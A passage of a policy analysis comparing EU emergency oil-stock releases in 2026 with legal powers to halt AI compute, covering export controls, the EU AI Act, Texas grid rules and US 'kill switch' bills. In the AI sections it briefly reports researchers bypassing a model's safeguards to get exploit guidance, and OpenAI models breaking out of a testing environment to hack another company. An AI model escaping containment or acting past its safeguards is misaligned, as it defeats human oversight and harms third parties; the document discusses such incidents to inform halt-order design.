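| Public | Germany 19.5, Hungary 6.1, Austria 2.4, Czechia 2.2, Ireland 1.7, Denmark 1.2, Estonia 0.3 | 33.4 |
| Companies | Spain 11.6, Italy 10.0, Poland 7.5, Sweden 2.1, Portugal 2.0, Lithuania 0.6, Luxembourg 0.1 | 33.9 |
| Not yet specified | France 14.6, Netherlands 5.4, Greece 2.0, Finland 1.8, Belgium 0.3, Latvia 0.3 | 24.4 |

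Within the EU, public and company stocks contributed almost equally. Most of the difference from the European figure is due to Britain and Türkiye, which pledged 25.7 million barrels from companies. The IEA warned that the split could change, and it does not appear to have published a final one. If all of France's oil came from SAGESS, its stock agency, that alone would raise the public total to 48.0 million barrels and put it above the company total.

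### Why states with agencies drew on companies

In a mixed system, a government can release public stocks, company stocks or both. Spain's whole pledge came from companies, although its agency covers 42 days of stocks. Denmark pledged only public stocks. Japan used both, with 54.0 million barrels from the state and 25.8 million from companies. Governments do not seem to have explained publicly how they made this choice.

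Spain most likely lowered the companies' stockholding duty because it was convenient. The government can do this by order, without a tender, and the agency does not have to buy replacement oil later. The companies were also unlikely to object, because they already held far more than required.

Using company stocks first also saves the oil that the government controls most directly for a worse crisis. Spain had used CORES's oil in April 2025, when it wanted to offer fuel to wholesalers. In March 2026 it needed to contribute a number of barrels to a worldwide total, and it mattered less who bought them. On this view, the choice makes sense only if the companies sell their oil.

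### Pledges and deliveries

European countries had released 63 million barrels by July, or 53% of the 117.8 million in the IEA's country table. There are no comparable delivery figures for each state, so the table below combines national orders with changes in stocks. The IEA expected the first European oil at the end of March, but apart from Hungary's monthly stock figures, little evidence shows when each country's oil began to move.

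| State | Whose oil | Pledge (million barrels) | First known step | Evidence of delivery by summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Agency | 6.1 | Stocks fell during March | About 4.5 million barrels of finished fuels gone by 31 March |
| Germany | Agency | 19.5 | Ordinance of 17 March | Ordinance covered about 4 million barrels, plus jet fuel |
| Spain | Companies | 11.6 | Duty lowered by 4 days in March | Enough to free about 5 million barrels |
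| Italy | Companies | 10.0 | No date found | Stocks at least 13 days lower in July than at the start of the year |
| Luxembourg | Companies | 0.1 | Announcement of 12 March | No figure found |
| Netherlands | Not specified | 5.4 | First draws announced around July | No figure found |

Hungary pledged almost all the finished products held by its agency, HUSA, which had 0.80 million tonnes, or roughly 6.2 million barrels, at the end of January. HUSA's gasoline and diesel stocks fell steeply during March. If its stocks at the end of February were similar to January's, that fall means about three quarters of the pledge left the agency within three weeks of the IEA's decision. HUSA then rebuilt most of its stocks by the end of June, while other countries were still releasing theirs. This helped Hungary's own security but reduced what its release added to the European market over the whole period.

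Germany also acted quickly, issuing an ordinance six days after the IEA's decision. But the crude and diesel in it came to only about 4 million barrels, a fifth of the pledge. The ordinance also covered jet fuel, but making up the rest would have taken almost 2 million tonnes of it, nearly a quarter of all the finished products that the agency, EBV, held a year earlier. The government therefore almost certainly needed further ordinances. Because the agency can sell only what the ministry has released, politicians decide when the remainder can be sold.

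Spain's first step also covered only part of its pledge. The country uses roughly 1.3 million barrels of oil a day, so lowering the duty by four days freed about 5 million barrels, less than half of what it had promised. It is unclear how much of this amount companies sold.

Italy gives better evidence that company stocks can fall. It met the EU minimum of 90 days at the start of 2026 but had only 77 days of stocks in July. Italy's net imports are about a million barrels a day, so a fall of 13 days is about 13 million barrels, at least as much as it pledged to release. The change of reference year on 1 July may explain a few of those days, and some of the oil may have come from public stocks. Even so, stocks did fall in a country whose government relied on companies to hold them.

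### Oil that leaves the statistics but not the tank

Eurostat's stock figures provide a rough check on the total. Emergency stocks were back at about 108.5 million tonnes in the first quarter and had fallen to 103.5 million by July. That drop of 5 million tonnes is about 37 million barrels, or 40% of what the EU states had pledged.

More than half of that fall came in July, when emergency stocks dropped by 2.5%. States also switch to a new reference year in July. If a country imported less oil in 2025 than in 2024, its companies' duty would have fallen on 1 July, and some of their emergency stock would have become commercial stock without being moved. Eurostat reported that commercial stocks rose that month. The EU-wide figures don't show how much oil only changed category, but they are consistent with a good deal of it having done so.

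Lowering a company's stock obligation reduces recorded emergency stocks even if the company sells nothing. Suppose a company holds 60,000 tonnes of diesel, all of it emergency stock, and its government lowers the obligation by 5,000 tonnes. The register now shows 55,000 tonnes of emergency stock and 5,000 tonnes of commercial stock. When an agency's stock falls by 5,000 tonnes, somebody has normally taken delivery of the fuel. This makes releases from agency stocks easier to verify, whether or not those stocks move faster.

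Argus Media reported that the Commission planned to run an EU Fuel Observatory from May 2026 to track production, trade and stocks of transport fuels. If the observatory published companies' sales alongside their stocks, outsiders could tell whether a lower stockholding duty had put more fuel on the market.

### The Druzhba stoppage

Hungary and Slovakia had a more pressing reason for the releases they had notified by 4 March, because the Druzhba pipeline, which brings Russian crude to refineries in both countries, had stopped. This allowed them to use Article 20's route for local crises.

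This use is closer to the purpose of emergency stocks than a release meant to calm prices. A refinery that has lost its pipeline supply needs a particular kind of crude at a particular place, and a landlocked country cannot replace it with a tanker delivery. Both countries have stock agencies, so their governments could offer crude without first asking several companies to give up some of theirs.

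The stoppage may also explain why Hungary pledged only finished products, which left its stock agency's remaining crude for the country's refinery. Slovakia, an IEA member, may be missing from the IEA's table because the stoppage had already led it to draw on its stocks.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that agencies handle such emergencies better, because no EU state that relies entirely on companies lost a main pipeline that year. In Sweden, for example, a refinery can receive crude by sea, so the same design failure would have had milder consequences there.

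### The October pledge

By autumn the problem was diesel, which had reached record prices in many markets after wars in Iran and Ukraine damaged refineries and disrupted tanker traffic. At the end of September President Donald Trump raised the possibility of banning American diesel exports. The United States supplies about half of the seaborne diesel that Europe imports from outside the region, according to Jyllands-Posten's *EU overvejer at frigive diesel for at få brændstofpriser ned* (2026). The US government also pressed Europe to release diesel from its reserves immediately.

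On 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel. Five days later the IEA agreed to speed up its March release, which it expected to bring roughly 100 million barrels to market. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that analysts and some governments doubted this was a new intervention of that size.

The release figures support the doubters. Members had released about 325 million barrels by 7 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). The 100 million still to come would bring the total to about 425 million, almost exactly the total in the March table.

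On 29 October twelve EU countries promised to release 42.6 million barrels by the end of January 2027, including 20.5 million of diesel. Gulf News' *EU nations vow to release 42.6m barrels of oil after G7 pledge* (2026) lists them as Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. (Euronews' *EU countries pledge 20.5mn diesel barrels as winter supply fears grow* (2026) counts eleven.)

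Most of these barrels were probably part of the March pledge. Energy commissioner Dan Jorgensen said that in making the promise, states had "reaffirmed their commitment" to an accelerated release. The twelve had pledged 58.1 million barrels in March, so they could still have owed 42.6 million. Earlier in October, IEA executive director Fatih Birol had asked countries with outstanding commitments to hurry and to put diesel first, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*.

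Some of the oil could still be additional to the March pledges. Birol also asked countries that had met their pledges to consider releasing more diesel, and the twelve do not seem to have published an explanation of how the oil relates to their March figures. A state may also have replaced crude it promised in March with diesel, which would change the type of fuel without adding to the total.

If all 42.6 million barrels were left over from the original pledge, the twelve had delivered only 15.5 million barrels, or 27% of that pledge, by late October. IEA members as a whole had delivered 76% of theirs by 7 October. The last European barrels would reach the market almost eleven months after the IEA's decision.

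Signing the October pledge can serve as a rough sign that a state still had oil to deliver. Grouped by whether they signed, the 20 EU states divide as follows.

| Stocks pledged in March | States | States that signed in October | March pledges of all states (million barrels) | March pledges of those that signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 7 | 2 | 33.4 | 20.7 |
| Companies | 7 | 5 | 33.9 | 14.8 |
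| Not specified | 6 | 5 | 24.4 | 22.6 |

Company stocks look slower than public stocks by number of states, since five of the seven states that used company stocks signed in October, compared with two of the seven that used public stocks. By volume, public stocks look slower, because the states that signed in October had pledged 62% of the public oil but only 44% of the company oil. Germany accounts for nearly all of the 62%, and without it company stocks would look slower by volume too.

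Signing the statement also doesn't reliably indicate delay. Italy signed although its stocks had fallen by more than its pledge. Spain did not sign, but its first cut in the stockholding duty covered less than half of its pledge. A government might also sign a statement aimed at Washington for diplomatic reasons. With so few countries and such a crude measure, the data show no consistent difference in speed between the designs.

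### Why the comparison is difficult

**The states pledged different kinds of oil.** Finished fuels made up 82% of the EU company stocks in the March table and 65% of the public stocks, excluding Germany, whose split was not yet available. For example, Austria and Czechia pledged only public crude, while Spain and Italy pledged only fuels from companies. The directive's rules on specific stocks would suggest the opposite pattern, since they aim at public reserves of finished fuel.

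An agency might sell crude slowly through no fault of its own, because too few refineries have spare capacity to take it. The countries behind the October pledge also urged the Commission to make sure the EU has working refineries, which suggests they saw this problem.

Location also matters. Luxembourg has no refinery, so the crude that the IEA listed as its contribution would have gone to a refiner in another country. That could help the world market but would not supply Luxembourg's filling stations. Hungary is landlocked and had just lost a pipeline, so it had more reason than most countries to release finished fuels in March.

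Prices moved too much for spring and autumn deliveries to be comparable. After the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, crude markets cooled and the world began rebuilding its oil stocks, which grew by an average of 3.9 million barrels a day over the next three weeks, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited by S&P Global. Companies had a reason to sell in spring if they expected cheaper oil in summer, and a reason to wait if they expected a diesel shortage in winter. An agency under a ministry's orders would be less affected by such expectations, although the same forecasts could influence the ministers who give the orders.

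Political reluctance probably explains more of the delay than any of this. *EU mulls mandatory jet fuel sharing if shortage hits* (Lecca, 2026) reports that in April the EU's transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas, denied there was a jet fuel crunch, described the release of emergency stocks as conditional, and warned that member states might have to share fuel if shortages came. On 23 July, during renewed fighting, the oil coordination group still found no supply problem, with commercial stocks and other suppliers able to meet demand, according to the European Commission's *Oil Coordination Group confirms no immediate supply concerns in the EU* (2026).

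A government that believes this has good reason to keep its reserve, because it may need the oil more in a few months and must later buy back whatever it sells. Traders told S&P Global that rebuilding stocks could support oil demand for at least a year after the conflict. IEA governments still had oil to offer in October, with about 1.1 billion barrels of public stocks, including more than 200 million barrels of diesel.

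The main change in October was in political pressure. Jorgensen acknowledged that a secure supply might not matter to people struggling with their bills. The 2026 release therefore measured how willing governments were to use their stocks at least as much as how well agencies and companies could deliver them. Ownership of the stocks did not prevent months of delay, which is a reason for a law that must work within hours or days to settle in advance who gives the order and when.

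### The proposal to replace the directive

The European Commission discussed its reform of the directive with invited experts in two online workshops. It says the workshop on 2 July covered earlier evaluations and the lessons of the crisis, and the one on 23 July covered policy options. S&P Global reported that, in a note for these discussions, the Commission singled out the EU's dependence on imported jet fuel and the need to protect military supplies, but did not blame agencies or companies for the "concrete operational failures" it found.

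A document reported on 20 November would bring the armed forces' needs into the planning and assessment of national emergency stocks, according to Euronews' *Brussels puts military fuel needs at heart of new oil security strategy* (2026). NATO and EU states had earlier advised keeping military stocks separate from civil ones, and the present directive does not count military stocks. If a country's 90 days of stocks had to serve the armed forces as well, civilians would have less to rely on in a war, even though the legal requirement would still be 90 days.

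The 2 December proposal to replace the directive is half of an energy security package, and the other half covers gas and electricity, as Προκοπίου reported. The oil half would put more emphasis on diesel and jet fuel reserves, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU energy security overhaul amid ‘dangerous times’* (2026).

Press accounts of the proposal cover which fuels states should store and how the Commission would coordinate a crisis. They mention no change to who may hold the stocks, to companies' right to delegate or to tickets. But a shift to diesel and jet fuel would still affect agencies, companies and tickets. EBV, whose stocks are 61% crude, might have to exchange some of it for products that cost more to store. Companies that now meet much of their duty with crude would face the same expense. Crude tickets would become less useful, and diesel tickets would probably cost more because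 more buyers would want them.

In the gas half of the package, the Commission is more definite about who should carry the risk. It wants to let the EU's 90% target for filling gas storage expire at the end of 2027 and rely more on suppliers' duty to secure gas for protected customers. It acknowledged criticism that the storage target had affected prices. Suppliers could meet their duty with a combination of storage, import contracts, options to buy gas and reductions in demand. A similar rule for oil would let companies meet part of their duty with contracts for future supply. That would be cheaper than filling tanks but a poor reserve against the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, because the contracted oil might have to pass through the strait.

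A spokesperson for the Dutch economics ministry told S&P Global that it saw no clear reason to raise the 90-day reserve baseline. The European tank storage association, FETSA, argues for larger stocks and more finished products. Its members operate almost 800 terminals and would earn money from both.

The 2026 release supports the Dutch position on quantity. European governments delivered slowly while they still had large reserves, so a 100-day requirement would not obviously have put more diesel on the market in October. But the release supports FETSA's position on which fuels to hold, since diesel was the fuel that ran short. FETSA's argument for larger stocks would be stronger if the war lasted much longer. Its executive director, Ravi Bhatiani, said the present stocks were designed for events such as a refinery interruption or a few days' closure of the Suez Canal.

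Cost may decide whether the reform goes ahead. Refined products cost more than crude, and jet fuel needs higher-standard storage. Supporters of larger stocks have suggested owning them collectively or using defence budgets. Bhatiani called the reform a potential "fiscal headache" and feared that politicians would lose interest once the pressure eased. Maurits Kreijkes of the Dutch storage company Evos thought in July that the Commission was gathering information rather than steering towards more days of stocks.

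Bhatiani also wants private operators to have "risk preparedness" obligations, modelled on the EU's Critical Raw Materials Act. For a storage firm, these could include keeping spare pumps, backup power and enough staff to load trucks around the clock. Agencies and companies often depend on the same terminals to get their oil out, and such obligations would address that weakness in a way that larger stocks would not.

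## What governments can already order compute owners to do

Oil stock agencies often depend on terminals that other firms run. Similarly, AI developers often train their models in other firms' data centres, so a government that wants to stop AI work has to decide whether to order the developer or the data centre's owner to act. Most existing powers apply to the developer and its finished models. In June 2026 the US government used one of these powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models, but there is no public sign that it ordered anyone to switch off chips.

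### Who owns AI compute

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that power and cool the chips. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

One bill before the US Congress covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer with 100,000 chips would reach that number in about 29 days if each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieved 40% of that speed. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would draw 140 megawatts throughout, about as much as 115,000 American homes.

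Some companies, such as Google, design chips, run data centres and train their own models. In other cases the work involves three firms. At a large site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle provides the computing as a cloud company, and OpenAI uses it for its models. In such cases, the operator of the building can cut the power but may not know what the chips are doing. The cloud company can suspend a customer's account. Often only the developer knows which computing job is training which model.

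Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated, though the best public figures are old for such a fast-growing industry. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they identified, up from 40% in 2019. About 75% of the computing power identified was in the United States and 15% in China, but the data covered only 10–20% of the world total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are among the largest owners, so orders to a few American companies could affect much of the world's large-scale AI computing.

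### What a halt order might require

A halt order could contain one or more of these instructions.

| Instruction | Who could carry it out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a named training run | The developer, or the cloud company by suspending its account | Outsiders may be unable to identify the run |
| Limit the power used for AI | The data centre operator | Harmless work stops too, unless the order says what to cut |
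| Refuse a customer | The cloud company | The customer may return under another name or go elsewhere |
| Preserve records | The developer and the cloud company | Systems may delete logs automatically within days |

Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights, and can resume a stopped training run from the latest one. The order should therefore specify whether the developer may keep the checkpoints and whether it may move them to another data centre. Otherwise the developer could stop the run in Texas and continue it in Norway a few days later.

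An order to stop training also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three abilities a government may need: restricting training, inference, and post-training, the further training that changes what a finished model can do. If the danger comes from a finished model, the government mainly needs to restrict inference. That may mean stopping many small jobs in several data centres instead of one large training run.

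### Why some researchers want the ability built first

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They want governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work before they need it. One of their scenarios is a "last-minute wake-up", in which leaders act only after AI has caused substantial harm. Governments would then have to deal with the emergency before they could set up a worldwide system for monitoring compute. Chips also become harder to track the longer governments wait, because there are more of them.

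They rated how ready each technical measure was. "High" meant no technological hurdles and "low" meant that not even a working prototype existed.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Monitoring or restricting computing at the data centre | High |
| Gathering AI compute in a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
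| Deciding which data centres need monitoring | Medium |
| Monitoring or restricting computing through software | Low |
| Building location checks or usage limits into chips | Low |

These were preliminary estimates by people who favour such powers, but they suggest that a simple halt order needs little new technology, since a data centre can already switch off its chips. Stopping one model while leaving other work running is harder, because it relies more on the measures rated low. Barnett and colleagues also consider shutting down an AI system relatively straightforward while it is confined to data centres. They are unsure whether a shutdown would be technically feasible if the system had spread to personal computers.

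They acknowledge that halting some AI work would delay some of its benefits and greatly expand government authority over the industry. But they expect regulation to be much more invasive if it starts after dangerous systems are in use. This is a good argument for preparing registers, contacts and shutdown procedures, which cost little and restrict nobody until a government uses them. It is a weaker argument for building controls into every chip, which would affect owners even if no emergency occurred.

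### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's new AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model would identify software weaknesses and show how to exploit them.

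The department used an "is-informed" letter, by which it tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. A letter is quick because the department does not have to write a general rule or consult the public.

The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the episode a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". If a company cannot separate the users an order covers from its other users, the order can stop much more than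 its text requires. An order covering one customer of a shared data centre could have the same effect.

Anthropic would have had little prospect of a quick court ruling. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. The civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

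Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for government review of new models. The order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted.

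The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Lawfare, a legal publication, reached a similar conclusion in October. Such pressure can work as fast as an order, but the company has no formal decision to challenge and the public has no criteria to examine.

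Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) criticised both the export controls and the limits on releases, arguing that they threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors develop and sell rival models. The objection is stronger against a permanent system of approvals than against a 19-day suspension. It would also apply to a long halt that only one country imposed, which is one reason MIRI's researchers want governments to coordinate.

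The June controls do little to show whether the government could stop a training run. They covered access to two finished models, and a developer using American staff and data centres may not be exporting anything. The United States also restricts who may obtain advanced chips and their computing power, but those rules are not designed to stop work already under way for a permitted customer.

An analyst quoted by CIO Dive named the Defense Production Act as another way for the government to affect a release. That Cold War law mainly lets the president make companies prioritise work needed for national defence. The president could use it to move other customers' jobs off a data centre to make room for the government's, but it would be an awkward basis for ordering the owner to leave the chips idle.

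### The EU's power to withdraw models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold.

Under Article 93 the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls these requests, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that does not comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600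 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The article sets no deadline for an emergency. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and an evaluation can also take time. National authorities can act faster against AI systems (products built with AI) that present a risk. Article 79 lets them order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system within 15 working days, or sooner if they choose.

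Both powers concern products on the EU market. A provider could comply by withdrawing a model from European customers while continuing to run it for Americans, even on the same chips. The withdrawal power is also poorly suited to a model still in training, which is not yet on the market. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to remove a model.

### Texas and the power supply

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies directly to data centres, though its purpose is to protect the electricity grid. It covers sites that demand at least 75 megawatts, enough for about 54,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Sites that connect to the grid after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator orders involuntary power cuts. In an emergency, the operator can also tell some large sites to use their backup generators or reduce their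 demand.

This power is closer to a halt order than either of the powers over models is. The equipment is in place before the emergency, and the utility can act even if the data centre's owner objects. Like a limit on oil consumption, it doesn't require anyone to judge what the user is doing.

The Texas law on cutting power to data centres gives the state little control over AI. A data centre with enough generators can continue training without grid power. One that has to reduce its demand can choose which jobs to stop, and would probably pause less urgent work to keep its most valuable training run going. The law also applies only during a power shortage, so Texas could not use it on the grounds that a model was dangerous. There appears to be no public record of a utility using the disconnection equipment on an AI data centre.

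| | US export controls | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Texas Senate Bill 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Access to a model | Presence of a model on the EU market | Electricity from the grid |
| Addressee | The exporter, in June a developer | The model's provider | Large electricity users and their utilities |
| Trigger | National security or foreign policy | Breach of duties or serious concern about risk | Grid emergency |
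| Speed | On receipt of a letter | No fixed deadline | During the emergency |
| Court review | Very limited | Court of Justice | State courts, normally afterwards |
| Penalty | Fine or prison | Fine | State utility penalties; the utility can also cut the supply |
| Known use against AI | June 2026 | None found | None found |

### Bills before the US Congress

Several American bills would give the government a clearer power to stop AI work. None was law on 4 December 2026.

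| Bill | Main power | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use | Introduced in the House on 23 July, since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders; officials could limit the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft of 2 December |
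| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Recently introduced in the Senate |

House lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A company without that ability could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million. The duty to prepare is useful because a company can't follow an order it doesn't know how to carry out.

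The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the procedure in most detail. The commerce secretary could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. If there was no time to hear the developer first, the secretary could issue a provisional order immediately. For an order served on 1 March 2027, the dates would be:

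- 1 March: the order takes effect
- 11 March: last day for the developer to request a hearing
- 10 April: last day for a decision, if the request arrived on 11 March
- 15 April: the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it
- 13 July: a final order issued on 14 April lapses unless the secretary renews it

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's 19-day suspension would have fitted within the provisional period. A lawsuit against the final order would not automatically suspend it, but the secretary would need new findings for each renewal of up to 90 days. The government could therefore act quickly at first, but would find a long halt increasingly hard to justify.

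Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost their user $4.8 million a day, and a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue earns $13.7 million a day. A large company might decide to finish a valuable run and pay the fine. The prison term of up to ten years for wilful violations is probably the stronger deterrent.

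The July text would also have made this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not have used an export control letter for that purpose. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it with her, has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, which also include SAFE and MONITOR.

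They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let a body in the Commerce Department require developers to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is one of the main inputs, so this could include a limit on the chips a developer uses. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, described the emergency power as limited to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

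Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Companies are also trying to influence what passes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

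All these bills focus on developers and their models. The July FRONTIER text goes somewhat further, because an order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer. A cloud company that knowingly kept a suspended training run going could face the same penalties as the developer. But the order would not have to name the cloud company, the data centre or the computing job. A cloud company that had not heard of the order would have no duty to stop the run. Even a company that knew of the order might need the developer's help to identify the run.

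## Choosing a design for halt orders to compute owners

The bills before Congress would bind AI developers more than the companies whose machines the developers use. Texas can have a utility cut a data centre's grid supply. However, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found none that covers servers, chips or the power supply. A government that wanted to send halt orders to compute owners would therefore need a new law, and it could adapt five designs from oil law. Nobody appears to have proposed oil stock rules as a model for halting AI, so the designs and the judgements about them are extrapolations unless credited to a named source. The prices and delays are assumptions.

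### Earlier comparisons between AI and oil

Most writers who compare AI with oil want more computing power in a crisis, not less. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* describes computing power as scarce, controllable and concentrated, like oil. *Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) argues that oil is a better analogy for AI than nuclear development, the more common comparison.

Some go further and propose reserves. Aethir's *Beyond the Chip* calls for "Strategic Compute Reserves" modelled on the American petroleum reserve, though Aethir sells computing power and would benefit from them. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* proposes that like-minded states guarantee each other access to AI, on the model of the IEA, whose members hold emergency oil and commit to collective action.

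During the COVID-19 pandemic, 43 organisations lent supercomputers to more than 100 research projects. The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a permanent version that the government could activate in any emergency. According to OODA Loop, the plan compares the reserve to the merchant marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a pool of commercial aircraft on call to the military.

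Leicht notes in *Datacenter Delusions* that a country can fill a petroleum reserve but cannot stockpile the output of AI models. A hospital that depends on a model would therefore lose access to it as soon as a halt began, whereas drivers can use stored fuel for months.

Research on AI governance cites nuclear precedents more often than oil stocks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also lists civil aviation, climate science, financial standards and arms control, but not oil stocks. The nuclear model is weak because inspectors can measure uranium but have no similar way to measure what an AI model can do. They can still count chips and read electricity meters, which is a reason to put part of the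 duty on compute owners.

### Where the comparison holds

Both industries have few large holders, so an authority could reach most of the computing power with a short list of telephone numbers.

Both duties also prepare for a rare event but require the holders to be ready every day. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that people who disagree about whether to halt AI development should still agree that humanity needs an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt it on demand.

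In both cases, the public depends on private property. German and EU judges accepted that a state may require oil companies to hold stocks for everyone's benefit if the burden is proportionate. No court appears to have decided whether the same reasoning covers a company whose machines run dangerous work, but it probably does, since the company's connection to the risk is at least as close as an oil importer's.

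Finally, oil stocks and AI compute are often in shared facilities. One tank can hold oil for a stock agency and two traders, and one data centre can run work for hundreds of customers. The law has to protect one owner's oil, or halt one customer's work, without disrupting the other users.

### Where it breaks down

An oil company can profit from a release because the government lets it sell oil when prices are high, but a halt order stops profitable work, so compute owners would have little reason to stop voluntarily. If a law covered 400,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, stopping them all would cost $19.2 million a day in lost rent, and the developers using them could lose much more. Chips are also scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as the tightest limit on AI companies' growth this year.

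The second difference is time. Europe's part of the 2026 oil release may take almost eleven months to complete. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its Fable 5 model in June, according to a news report that Perez cites.

Oil released in one country also helps its neighbours, but a halt order in one country can push AI work to another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their draft treaty would therefore cover as many countries as possible.

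**A partial halt can also achieve much less than a partial release of oil.** Governments that deliver 76% of the oil they promised still give the market 76% of the help, but if compute owners stop 76% of the chips in a training run, the developer may continue on the rest or move the run elsewhere.

### A public body with its own chips

The nearest equivalent to an oil stock agency is a public body that owns computing capacity. Several proposals would create such a body to widen access to compute. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) examined government purchases of AI chips for a public cloud. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) describe California's proposed CalCompute as a public AI compute reserve. Davies and Vipra (2025) define public compute loosely as government-funded access for particular groups.

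Such a body could stop its own chips in minutes without going to court or relying on a reluctant contractor. It could also reduce the harm from a wider halt, because hospitals and emergency services could move their work from private data centres to public machines.

But a stock agency's diesel replaces missing diesel, while a public body's 40,000 idle chips would do nothing to stop the other 360,000 from running. Buying chips is also expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 40,000 chips would cost $1.25 billion and all 400,000 would cost $12.5 billion, before buildings and electricity. EBV still benefits from oil it bought cheaply decades ago, but chips become outdated within years.

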